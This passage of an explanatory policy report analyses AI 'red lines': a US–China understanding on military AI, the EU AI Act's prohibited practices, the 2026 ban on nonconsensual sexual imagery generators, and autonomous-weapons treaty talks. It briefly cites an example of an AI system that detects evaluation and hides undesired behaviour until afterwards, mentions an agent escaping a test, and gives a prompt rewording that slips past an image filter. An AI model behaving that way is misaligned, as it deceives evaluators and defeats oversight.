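| What people must do | Keep "control" of the decision | Be "involved" |
| Chinese confirmation | Yes | None known |
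| Means of checking | None | None reported |

The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers more than the Lima statement, but its terms are looser and its form is considerably weaker. The change from "control" to "involved" matters most. Under the Lima statement a human makes the decision, whereas in Bessent's first version, taken literally, the AI makes it and a human takes some part. His account also covers nuclear weapons, since a nuclear strike would count as a major military action, but it requires less of the people in charge than the Lima statement did. Nothing suggests that either government regards the newer wording as a replacement for the Lima statement.

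### A swarm under the Shenzhen wording

Suppose a commander sends 200 armed drones to destroy mobile radars along an enemy coast. She chooses the stretch of coast, the type of target and a one-hour time limit, then releases the swarm. The drones divide the area among themselves, compare the vehicles they detect with stored images of radars, and attack any that match. One drone mistakes a hospital's generator truck for a radar and destroys it.

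The commander launched the operation, so the raid complies with Bessent's third version. No person took part in the drone's choice of the truck, so the raid breaches the first version if that choice counts as a military decision. Under the second version, lawyers would have to argue whether the relevant action is the raid, which is major, or the attack on one truck, which probably isn't.

Adding a human operator to approve targets would help less than it might seem. If each of the 200 drones proposes one target within ten minutes, a single operator has three seconds for each. Allowing thirty seconds per target would take ten operators. The commander could instead let the drones attack unless one operator vetoes the target in time. That operator would, in a sense, be involved in every attack, even if he was looking at another screen when the drone proposed its target.

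The enemy may also jam the radio link. The drones must then either break off or continue alone, and armed forces want autonomy largely because they expect jamming. A serious rule would have to specify which the drones should do. Requiring humans to be "involved" does not specify this, unless the commander's order before take-off counts as involvement.

The word "major" also creates a problem for small actions. Some exception for them is reasonable, since many warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles when there is no time to get human approval. But a rule limited to major actions might not cover a single drone sinking a patrol boat near Taiwan, a small action that could have enormous consequences.

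Outsiders would also struggle to prove a breach. The wrecked truck would look the same whether a person or a program had selected it as a target, and the evidence would be in the attacker's own records.

### What the understanding cost

Bessent stressed that the understanding would not affect the two countries' competition over AI. As he described it, the understanding would not stop either country from training a more capable model or putting it into a weapon. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had taken further steps to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad.

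The understanding could still constrain the two countries more than the Lima statement does. Neither country is known to have wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, but both are developing drones and other weapons that can operate with little supervision. If the two governments adopted Bessent's first version in writing and applied it to each choice of target, they would have to change some of their plans for these weapons. His third version would require almost no change, because people already decide when to start major operations.

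Neither government has indicated which version it accepts. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. UN talks on autonomous weapons, where the two countries could have turned the understanding into a proposal, ended that month without a firm commitment from anyone. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding in writing.

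## The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices

Unlike the understandings involving Biden, Trump and Xi, the European Union's AI Act is legally binding. The EU adopted it in June 2024, and it applies in all 27 member states, including to foreign companies that sell AI there. Article 5 contains the prohibitions, which have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that violates them risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. For a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, the EU chose risk management instead, with requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

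### The eight bans

In plain terms, Article 5 began with these rules:

- No one may use AI to manipulate or deceive people into decisions that cause significant harm.
- No one may use AI to exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that leads to such harm.
- No one may use AI to score people on their behaviour or personality and then treat them badly, if the treatment is disproportionate or the data came from an unrelated part of their lives.
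- No one may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime from a profile or personality traits alone.
- No one may use AI to build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras.
- Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- No one may use AI to work out a person's race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data such as their face or voice.
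- Police may not use AI to identify people at a distance in public places in real time, apart from some listed exceptions.

The EU added two more in 2026, on systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material.

The main guide to the original eight prohibitions is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), published two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. The Commission favours a narrow reading because breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines.

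A short list makes the bans look broader than they are. A welfare office may not cut a family's housing benefit because an AI system marked the parents down for unpaid parking fines, which have nothing to do with housing. But the office may use AI to check whether the family qualifies, and a bank may use it to estimate whether the family would repay a loan. A shop may use AI to try to read its customers' moods, as far as data protection law allows, because the ban on inferring emotions covers only work and education.

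The Commission expects most systems that escape a ban through an exception to count as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk uses until December 2027. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, criticises the delay for leaving people without those safeguards in the meantime.

### Supplying a system as well as using it

Seven of the eight bans cover three acts: placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A company places a system on the market when it first makes it available in the EU as part of its business, whether paid or free, and whether as a download or over the internet. Putting a system into service means supplying it to its first user or starting to use one's own. Use covers everything afterwards, including misuse that the supplier could not have foreseen.

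Article 5 applies to sellers as well as users. If a firm sells call centres a program that detects anger in their employees' voices, a ban on use alone would require regulators to find every call centre that switched it on, but Article 5 lets them act against the seller before the program is used on any employee. The employer is also liable, whatever its contract with the seller says. However, the seller of a general-purpose system that can also recognise emotions may not know where customers will use it. The Commission expects such a seller to exclude the forbidden use in its terms and to act if it learns of misuse.

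*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, concludes that the Act prohibits practices and not technology. That is right for most of the list, but the distinction hardly matters for a program whose only purpose is to scrape faces into a database, since nobody may lawfully sell or use it in the EU. This ban is closer to a limit on releasing certain systems than the use-based prohibitions that the United States and China discussed.

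The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. For example, the Commission says developers may experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory. Article 5 therefore would not prevent a company from training a model that is extremely good at manipulation.

The rules are less clear when a company uses such a model internally. The Commission counts in-house development and deployment as putting a system into service, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that this is hard to reconcile with the exemption for development. EDRi also complains that European companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

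### Harmful manipulation, clause by clause

The ban on manipulation has several conditions, and a regulator must establish all of them.

The ban covers only systems that use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. An image that flashes past too quickly to notice is subliminal. Messages tailored to someone's psychological weaknesses can be manipulative even if the person notices the pressure, provided they cannot resist it. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to get money is deceptive. The European Commission reads "purposefully" to include manipulation that nobody planned, since a system may have picked up the technique from its training data or from training in which people's ratings rewarded it. Ordinary factual mistakes by a chatbot usually fall outside the ban if its maker has warned users and added safeguards.

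The technique must also materially distort behaviour by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Nobody can observe what a person would otherwise have decided, so the Commission borrows a test from consumer law and asks whether the technique is likely to have this effect on an average member of the target group. Where the manipulation is highly personal, regulators may consider the effect on the individual instead.

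Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Encouraging suicide clearly qualifies, but causing a bruise does not. A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the behaviour and the behaviour to the harm.

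The Commission's original proposal was narrower, covering only subliminal techniques and requiring an intention to distort behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour without that intention. The Forum's analysts still consider the threshold high and partly subjective. They note that automated political targeting could affect citizens significantly without doing them "significant harm" in the Act's sense. An AI system that persuaded a million people not to vote might therefore escape the ban, although the Global Call lists mass manipulation among the dangers of AI.

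One example in the European Commission's guidelines comes close to a rule on how frontier systems behave. It describes a system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission classes this as a deceptive technique, which Article 5 may prohibit. The Beijing scientists wanted to forbid such deception in itself, whereas under Article 5 a regulator would also have to show that it distorted somebody's decision and was likely to cause significant harm.

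### A chatbot that gives dangerous advice

The guidelines discuss chatbots built on general-purpose AI, including one meant to help people live healthily. It exploits the weaknesses of certain users and encourages them to exercise hard without resting or drinking water, which could give some of them a heart attack. The company did not intend this, but the Commission would still apply the ban if users could be expected to follow the advice and the company had not taken appropriate precautions.

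If a small company built a chatbot on a large laboratory's model and a woman used the chatbot at home, most of the responsibility under Article 5 would fall on the small company. It is the system's "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a system and supplies it under their own name. Before release, the company has to take proportionate measures against foreseeable manipulation, such as safer design, technical safeguards, user controls and clear information about what the chatbot cannot do. It must also keep checking the chatbot after release, since an update could make it unlawful.

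The laboratory's position is different because Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a model becomes part of a system only when somebody builds a product around it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission explicitly extended the bans to general-purpose systems but not to models. If the laboratory supplies only the model, it is probably not responsible under Article 5 for the dangerous advice, though the Act gives it other duties. If it also runs its own public chatbot, it is the provider of that chatbot and has to meet the same standard as the small company.

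The woman has no obligations, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A gym that offered the chatbot to its members would be a "deployer", an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. If the gym removed the safeguards so that the chatbot would shame members for taking a day off, and someone suffered serious harm, the gym could be in breach. A man who used the chatbot to drive his former partner to self-harm could not rely on the exemption, since the European Commission does not regard crimes as purely personal activity.

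The ban on manipulation is written as a red line, but for general-purpose chatbots it works largely as a duty to manage risk. A provider that tested its chatbot properly and added good safeguards may not breach the ban even if a user is badly hurt, particularly if something else in the user's life caused the harm. Lawyers will argue about what was foreseeable, feasible and proportionate, as they would under a product safety law.

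### Live facial recognition by the police

The ban on police use concerns "real-time remote biometric identification", in which a camera scans passers-by without their active involvement and software compares their faces, or features such as their gait, with a database. The ban covers only use, so companies may still sell these systems. It does not cover passport gates, where travellers knowingly present themselves, or searches of recorded footage, for which the Act has separate safeguards. A search run after a short delay still counts as real-time, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly.

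Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the full exceptions. Police may use live identification where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
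- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The list of crimes has sixteen entries, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and environmental crime.

Each member state decides whether to allow any of the exceptions, and police in a country without a suitable national law are not allowed to use live identification. Denmark and Ireland may decide not to apply this ban because they have opt-outs from EU policy on justice and policing.

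Before officers can use the system to look for a kidnapped girl in a railway station, for example, their force must have assessed its effects on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must then authorise the search, limited to a particular time, place and person. In an emergency, officers can start immediately but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on anyone based solely on a match. Afterwards they must notify two regulators, which report to the Commission each year, and the Commission publishes overall figures.

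These serious safeguards make secret routine use by police unlawful, but the cameras would still have to scan everyone in the station to find one girl. A country that wants to use the exceptions needs the cameras, software and databases that the ban was meant to keep out of public life. A later government could also widen its national law up to the limits of the Act.

### How the police ban shrank

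The ban on live biometric identification by police followed a long dispute. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a ban with exceptions similar to today's. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions, which would have covered private operators too. Most governments wanted their police to keep the technology. Parliament and the governments reached a deal in three days of talks that ended on 8 December 2023, and biometric surveillance was among the last points they settled.

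| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned for everyone | Banned for police, with exceptions |
| Search for suspects | 32 types of crime, maximum sentence of three years or more | Not allowed | 16 types of crime, maximum sentence of four years or more |
| Search of recorded footage | Allowed as a high-risk use | Only for serious crimes, with a judge's permission | Allowed as a high-risk use, usually with authorisation |

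Parliament lost its complete ban but gained a shorter list of crimes, tighter conditions and several bans that the Commission had not proposed, including those on scraping facial images and on inferring emotions at work. The governments accepted real restrictions on their police, whereas Biden and Xi did not have to accept any on their armed forces when they met in Lima.

Still, the outcome is a warning for anyone who hopes to use these bans as a model. Most of the eight mainly restrict companies, or practices that few European governments were eager to defend. Governments themselves wanted to use live identification, and the ban on it has the longest exceptions.

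### The exclusion for defence and national security

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. France pressed for a broad exclusion, and the EU's treaties already leave national security to the member states.

The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service can benefit from it. If police borrow a military system to investigate crimes, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells one system to both police and intelligence services must also comply. The European Commission cites rulings in which the Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The interior ministry in the earlier example could not exempt its social scoring project by moving it to the intelligence service, unless the project served only national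 security.

Law enforcement and national security are hard to separate in practice, particularly in terrorism cases. Under the Act, a police force that scans faces in a station to find a suspected bomber needs a national law allowing it and an authorisation. The Act's prohibition does not cover an intelligence service that does the same to protect national security, so the Act requires neither, though the service may need permission under national law.

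### Fines without cases

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine its own public authorities, so in some countries a police force might break the ban without risking a fine. For EU institutions, the maximum fine is €1.5 million.

National regulators enforce the bans through a system the EU originally designed for product safety. They can open a case on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with reason to suspect a breach. If a case crosses borders, the Commission can decide whether an AI practice is prohibited, so that the same practice is not allowed in one country and banned in another. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

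Many countries have divided enforcement of the bans among several bodies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, France's data protection authority handles five of the bans, including those on crime prediction and live identification, while the audiovisual regulator and the consumer protection office share the two on manipulation and exploitation. In February 2026, Ireland's government proposed splitting the bans among its central bank, workplace commission, media regulator and data protection commission, with a new AI office to coordinate them.

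Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Denmark and Italy passed the necessary laws that year. But AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), citing a European Parliament research paper, reports that the EU's list of national contact points had only eight entries by March 2026. A listed authority may still lack the staff to investigate anyone. Some regulators have begun to advise companies. For example, *Prohibited practices*, a web page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains the bans and how they relate to the high-risk rules.

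The Future of Privacy Forum says enforcement of the bans could begin in August 2025, while AI Law Wiki says August 2026. The dates differ because the article on fines took effect in August 2025, but the chapter on investigations and complaints did not take effect until August 2026. The bans were therefore law for eighteen months before all the provisions for enforcing them took effect.

Both sources report no enforcement action, the first as of early 2026 and the second as of April. No fine or formal case under the eight original bans is publicly known from the following months, up to early December 2026. The lack of cases does not show that everyone complies, because the authorities are new and some breaches are hard to notice. A worker may not know that software is rating her mood, and someone a chatbot has manipulated may never complain. But the lack of cases could also mean that the bans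 deter breaches, as companies may have quietly withdrawn doubtful products.

Older laws have a longer enforcement record. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of online photographs. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 under data protection law, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. The AI Act's ban on the untargeted scraping of facial images therefore prohibited a practice that European regulators were already treating as illegal. The ban made the rule clearer and raised the possible fines, but the EU gave up little by adopting it.

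### Wider agreement on weaker texts

In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation against social scoring, including China. The recommendation also opposes mass surveillance and makes no exception for the police or the security services. On paper, it is stricter than Article 5, which has no general ban on mass surveillance.

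But the recommendation is a political commitment. It does not define either practice, so a government can run a vast camera network and deny that this amounts to mass surveillance. UNESCO helps countries assess their policies and asks them to report on progress, but it cannot investigate or fine them. China accepted the text while operating one of the largest camera networks in the world. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

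Unlike the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law does not itself ban any use of AI. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its convention opened for signature in September 2024 and is legally binding on states that ratify it. Each party must assess whether it needs a ban, a moratorium or other measures for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes this assessment honestly meets the obligation even if it decides to ban nothing.

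The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, parties can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take other measures. Parties must report regularly to a joint conference, which can discuss their choices but cannot impose a ban. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States all signed on the first day, and the Biden administration could do so without agreeing to prohibit any use of AI.

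## The EU's 2026 ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent

The two bans the EU added to Article 5 in 2026 regulate the design of AI systems more than the original eight do. One is on sexual images of real people made without their consent, and the other is on child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover programs built to make such material, as well as general image generators that can make it and lack adequate safeguards.

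### Eleven months from scandal to ban

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the site's chatbot, to undress her. Grok posted the resulting pictures publicly. Many showed women in bikinis or transparent underwear, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. X restricted the feature in January after several governments protested, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms. In February, 61 authorities from around the world expressed concern about image generators built into social media, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about genAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*.

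The AI Act was little help at the time. Its only specific rule on deepfakes was a duty to label them, which had not yet taken effect and would not have helped the women depicted.

But the EU was already amending the Act. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify the Act and postpone its rules for high-risk uses. The proposal contained no new bans, but Spain asked for one. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects what other governments thought of the idea in February. Ireland and Slovenia supported it, though Ireland asked for careful drafting and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU laws. Belgium shared the aim but did not want the ban to delay the package.

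Finland opposed adding any new prohibitions. The high-risk rules were due to start in August, and the EU had to adopt the package before then to postpone them. Finland argued that new bans would slow the talks and leave companies unsure which rules to prepare for. It objected to the timing and did not defend the tools.

In March, Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, both adopted negotiating positions that included a ban. Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective measures to stop users from making such images. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May. According to EDRi, the main dispute in the final talks was over industrial machinery, which suggests that the bans themselves caused relatively little disagreement. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the governments approved it on 29 June, according to the final text (Council of the European Union, 2026).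 The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The bans took effect about eleven months after the Grok scandal began, while the original eight took effect almost four years after the Commission's proposal. The comparison is a little unfair, because the newer bans could use the penalties and regulators of an existing law and were part of a package with a deadline that few governments wanted to miss. A separate law would probably have taken longer.

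EDRi and its allies thought the EU had moved too fast. Under Article 112 of the Act, the Commission reviews the list of prohibited practices every year, and the groups wanted any new ban to go through that procedure, with proper consultation of the people affected. They also complained that a popular ban improved the image of a package that weakened other protections. They have a point, since members of Parliament who wanted the ban also had to vote for the postponement. But Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of AlgorithmWatch had welcomed the planned ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, provided that it spared legitimate uses, two months before their organisation joined EDRi's call to reject the package.

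### The operative words

The first new ban, Article 5(1)(ba), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The material is lawful if the person explicitly consents to it, but agreeing to pose for the original photograph is not enough. The second ban, Article 5(1)(bb), covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law already defines it, regardless of consent.

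A further paragraph, 5(1a), limits both bans and treats suppliers and users separately. In the wording that Osborne Clarke reproduces:

- A provider may not supply a system if making the material is "the intended purpose of the AI system". It also may not supply a system whose design, training, capabilities or functions make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards".
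- A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating" the material.

The second condition for providers extends the ban beyond specialised apps, so a company can break it with a product designed for another purpose. The provider's safeguards must "reliably prevent" the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must correct any misuse that it observes or that others report.

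Lawmakers explained their intentions in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which are introductory paragraphs that guide courts but do not override the articles. The recitals narrow the ban on intimate images considerably:

| Covered without consent | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Realistic nude picture of a real colleague | Nude picture of an invented adult |
| Realistic sexual video with a real person's face | Cartoon or physically impossible body |
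| Fake sexual recording in a real person's voice | Swimsuit picture that reveals no intimate parts |
| Existing nude picture altered to expose more | Existing nude picture with better contrast |

The swimsuit entry matters because many of the pictures that caused the scandal showed women in bikinis. The ban does not apply to such a picture, however humiliating, unless it exposes the breasts, buttocks or genitals or shows sexual activity. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may still help the woman shown.

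### A nudification app

If a website invites visitors to upload a photograph of any woman and see her naked, nobody may supply it in the EU, because its advertising shows that this is its intended purpose. A regulator would not need to examine its safeguards.

The owner might then rewrite the advertising and tell customers to upload only pictures of themselves or of people who have agreed. That could work if purpose were the only test, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents. But the regulator could turn to the second condition, because customers will foreseeably upload pictures of other people and the site will produce nude versions every time. Under the recitals, a service meant for making nude pictures should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A box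 that the customer ticks does not meet this standard, since the person depicted may never learn that the site exists.

Many real sites seem to rely on that box. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz reported that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries when the ban took effect (Mantzarlis, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). They had tested ten sites by uploading a realistic picture of a woman who does not exist. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), citing WIRED, says eight sites removed some of her clothing and six undressed her completely without payment. Undressing an invented woman does not breach the ban, but the researchers found no meaningful safeguards, so the sites would presumably have done the same to a real one. Shultz said the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

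The test covered only the first day, when regulators had hardly had time to act. But it shows that outsiders can easily check for this kind of breach, because the testers needed only a picture and a web browser. By contrast, nobody can test from outside whether China or the United States has automated part of its nuclear command.

Stopping the sites is harder, particularly if their owners are anonymous or live outside Europe. The European Commission has therefore also turned to the companies that lead customers to the sites, asking Google, Apple and Meta on 2 December what they were doing to keep such apps off their services (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*).

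It is less certain whether the ban applies to the customer. The Commission considers that the exemption for personal use does not cover crimes, so whether a man who makes a fake nude image of his neighbour at home breaks Article 5 may depend on his country's criminal law. In Germany, making such images was not yet a separate offence when AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* appeared, though the justice ministry was drafting a bill. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes, but does not require them to criminalise making one and keeping it. The new ban therefore affects private users mainly by cutting off the supply of tools.

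### A general image generator

Suppose a company sells an image generator to advertisers, designers and hobbyists. The generator can edit photographs, and it can also draw a realistic naked body because its training data included nude pictures. The company never intended anyone to use it to make fake nude images of real people.

If a user can upload a colleague's photograph to an image generator, type "remove her clothes" and usually get a realistic nude, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. The company may not put the generator on the EU market without adequate safeguards, even if nearly all its customers use it to design posters. An advertising agency that uses the generator only for posters does not violate the ban, and neither does a user who gets a nude by accident.

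The recitals mention several ways the company could comply, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. The measures must match the state of the art and take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them. If users discover that the generator rejects "naked" but accepts "wearing a dress made of clear glass", the company has to fix the weakness, though one successful workaround does not by itself make the product illegal.

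The law is less clear about how many failures are too many. If users made a million attempts a month to undress someone and the safeguards stopped 99.9% of them, the generator would still produce a thousand abusive images. The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the outcome, but under the recitals it is enough to "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A company would cite that weaker wording to defend its safeguards against a victim's claim. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans, but they are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies had to start complying before the guidelines were final.

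The ban is hardest to apply to generators that anyone can download. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 5, but a developer cannot fix a copy on somebody else's computer. Deleting a line of code to switch off a filter would be hard to call a "significant technical modification", and the developer should have expected it. Retraining the model on thousands of nude photographs probably is significant. Regulators and courts will have to decide the cases in between. As with the older bans, a developer that publishes a model without building a system around it may fall outside Article 5.

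EDRi's groups argue that a company should not be liable merely because outsiders can break or adapt its general-purpose system. The final text largely addresses this concern, since liability requires both a reproducible outcome and inadequate safeguards. Their other worry, that companies will filter too much, is harder to dismiss. A company that risks a heavy fine for allowing too much, but no penalty for refusing too much, may block all nudity, including pictures for sexual health education and lawful work by consenting adults.

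### A limit on release

The rule is a red line in the ordinary sense for nudification apps, because no safeguard can make a product designed for abuse legal. It also sets a conditional, system-level limit on general image generators. A company may not release one that can make sexual images of people without their consent unless it has taken adequate measures to prevent this. Deciding which measures are adequate is a matter of risk management, but a product without them is prohibited.

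The lawmakers deliberately avoided restricting capabilities themselves. According to the recitals, the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. The company in the example may train its generator on nude pictures and experiment with it in the laboratory. It may even sell a generator that still has the ability, as long as the safeguards keep users from using it.

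Lawmakers could use the same structure for more dangerous outputs. Applied to instructions for making a biological weapon, it would ban the release of any system that foreseeably and reproducibly provides them and lacks adequate safeguards. That is close to one of the lines that the Beijing scientists proposed. But a standard that tolerates occasional failures suits a harm that happens to one victim at a time much better than one that could kill thousands at once. Testing would also be harder, because checking whether instructions for a pathogen would work takes rare expertise and may itself be dangerous, whereas anyone can see whether a picture shows a naked woman. The child abuse ban raises a milder form of this problem, since testers could commit a crime by producing the material. The EU lets them rely on exceptions in national criminal law, which can cover compliance testing.

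A limit on release also does not help with a system that escapes during development. An agent that breaks out of a test can do damage before its developer decides whether to release it, whereas an image generator in a laboratory harms nobody outside until someone uses it on their pictures.

### Why governments agreed so easily

Political conditions for the ban were unusually favourable. The victims, mostly women and girls, could describe what had happened to them, and hardly anyone would defend the practice in public. Much of the conduct was already illegal in many member states, and existing EU laws covered some of it. Most large AI companies already prohibited such images in their terms and had built filters against them, so the law mainly threatened specialised sites and companies with weak safeguards.

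Governments also gave up very little. Police forces had fought to keep live facial recognition, but they have no comparable use for fake nudes of real people. The law still lets them handle child abuse material when they need to for criminal investigations. No government had to fear that a rival would gain an economic or military advantage by allowing what the EU had banned. A limit on the general abilities of frontier systems would be much harder to agree on, because governments and companies want those abilities.

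## Autonomous weapons: the proposed bans and the treaty talks

Governments gave up very little when they banned fake nudes, but a ban on autonomous weapons could deprive them of weapons that many armed forces want and several are already developing. Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. In November 2026 the parties passed up their best chance so far to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons.

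### Two tiers

Most proposals follow a "two-tier" approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In the best-known version, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposes two bans.

The first ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict. An example is a drone that keeps learning after launch and changes what it treats as a target. A commander has to judge before an attack whether it will harm too many civilians, and cannot do so without knowing what the weapon will hit.

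The second would cover weapons designed or used to target people. A sensor may recognise a uniform or a rifle but miss that the soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, which would make attacking him illegal. The ICRC also objects on moral grounds to letting a machine decide to kill someone. This ban would still allow a weapon that destroys a tank with its crew inside, because the target is the tank.

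The ICRC wants limits on where, for how long and against which targets all other autonomous weapons may be used. In a working paper for the 2026 talks, the ICRC (2026) proposed restricting their targets to "military objectives by nature". A tank or a radar is military in itself, whereas a house becomes a lawful target only if the enemy is using it, which is much harder for software to judge.

In the earlier example, a commander sent 200 drones to destroy radars along a coast. The ICRC's two proposed bans might not cover her drones, since they target radars rather than people and she may understand them well. But one drone misidentified a hospital's generator truck as a radar. The ICRC also proposes keeping such weapons away from places where civilians are present, which would probably have prevented the mistake.

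### The December 2025 draft

A group of governmental experts worked on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026 under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Its mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. In den Bosch kept revising a single draft, known as the rolling text. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains wording the group had provisionally agreed on.

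It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the type of target in advance, or if its user only wants to damage objects.

The description leaves out decision-support software. If software proposes targets and an officer approves each one, the officer has intervened, even if each approval takes only three seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this approach is out of date, because the software that combines sensor data and picks targets now matters as much as the drone that delivers the explosive. CSIS would treat that software as a weapon system in its own right.

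The draft combines old law with new:

| December 2025 draft | Relation to existing law |
|---|---|
| No use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war | Restates it |
| No attacks on civilians | Restates it |
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Applies an existing principle to autonomy |
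| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of systems that cannot be used lawfully | Largely new |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | New wording, with disputed legal effect |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | New in detail, but only recommended |
| Legal review of new weapons | Already a duty for parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions |

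The phrase on human control is a compromise. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount of control can vary, so a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles far out at sea might need less supervision than a drone over a city. To provide control, the draft says that commanders should be able to anticipate a weapon's effects and deactivate it in time, and that the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement. These measures would make the phrase more specific, but the word "should" makes them recommendations rather than requirements.

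The clause on making and acquiring weapons comes closest to limiting the systems themselves. It would bar states from manufacturing, buying or storing autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, apart from a few for training and developing countermeasures. But hardly any weapon is illegal in every situation. Using a crude drone that attacks every vehicle it detects would be illegal in a town, but perhaps lawful in a desert that contained only enemy tanks. Its manufacturer could then argue that the clause does not apply.

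Each state would also judge its own weapons and would be expected to investigate its own incidents. The draft encourages governments to share their legal review practices voluntarily but provides for no inspections. Inspecting the hardware might not reveal much anyway, since the same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software.

### What the experts agreed in September

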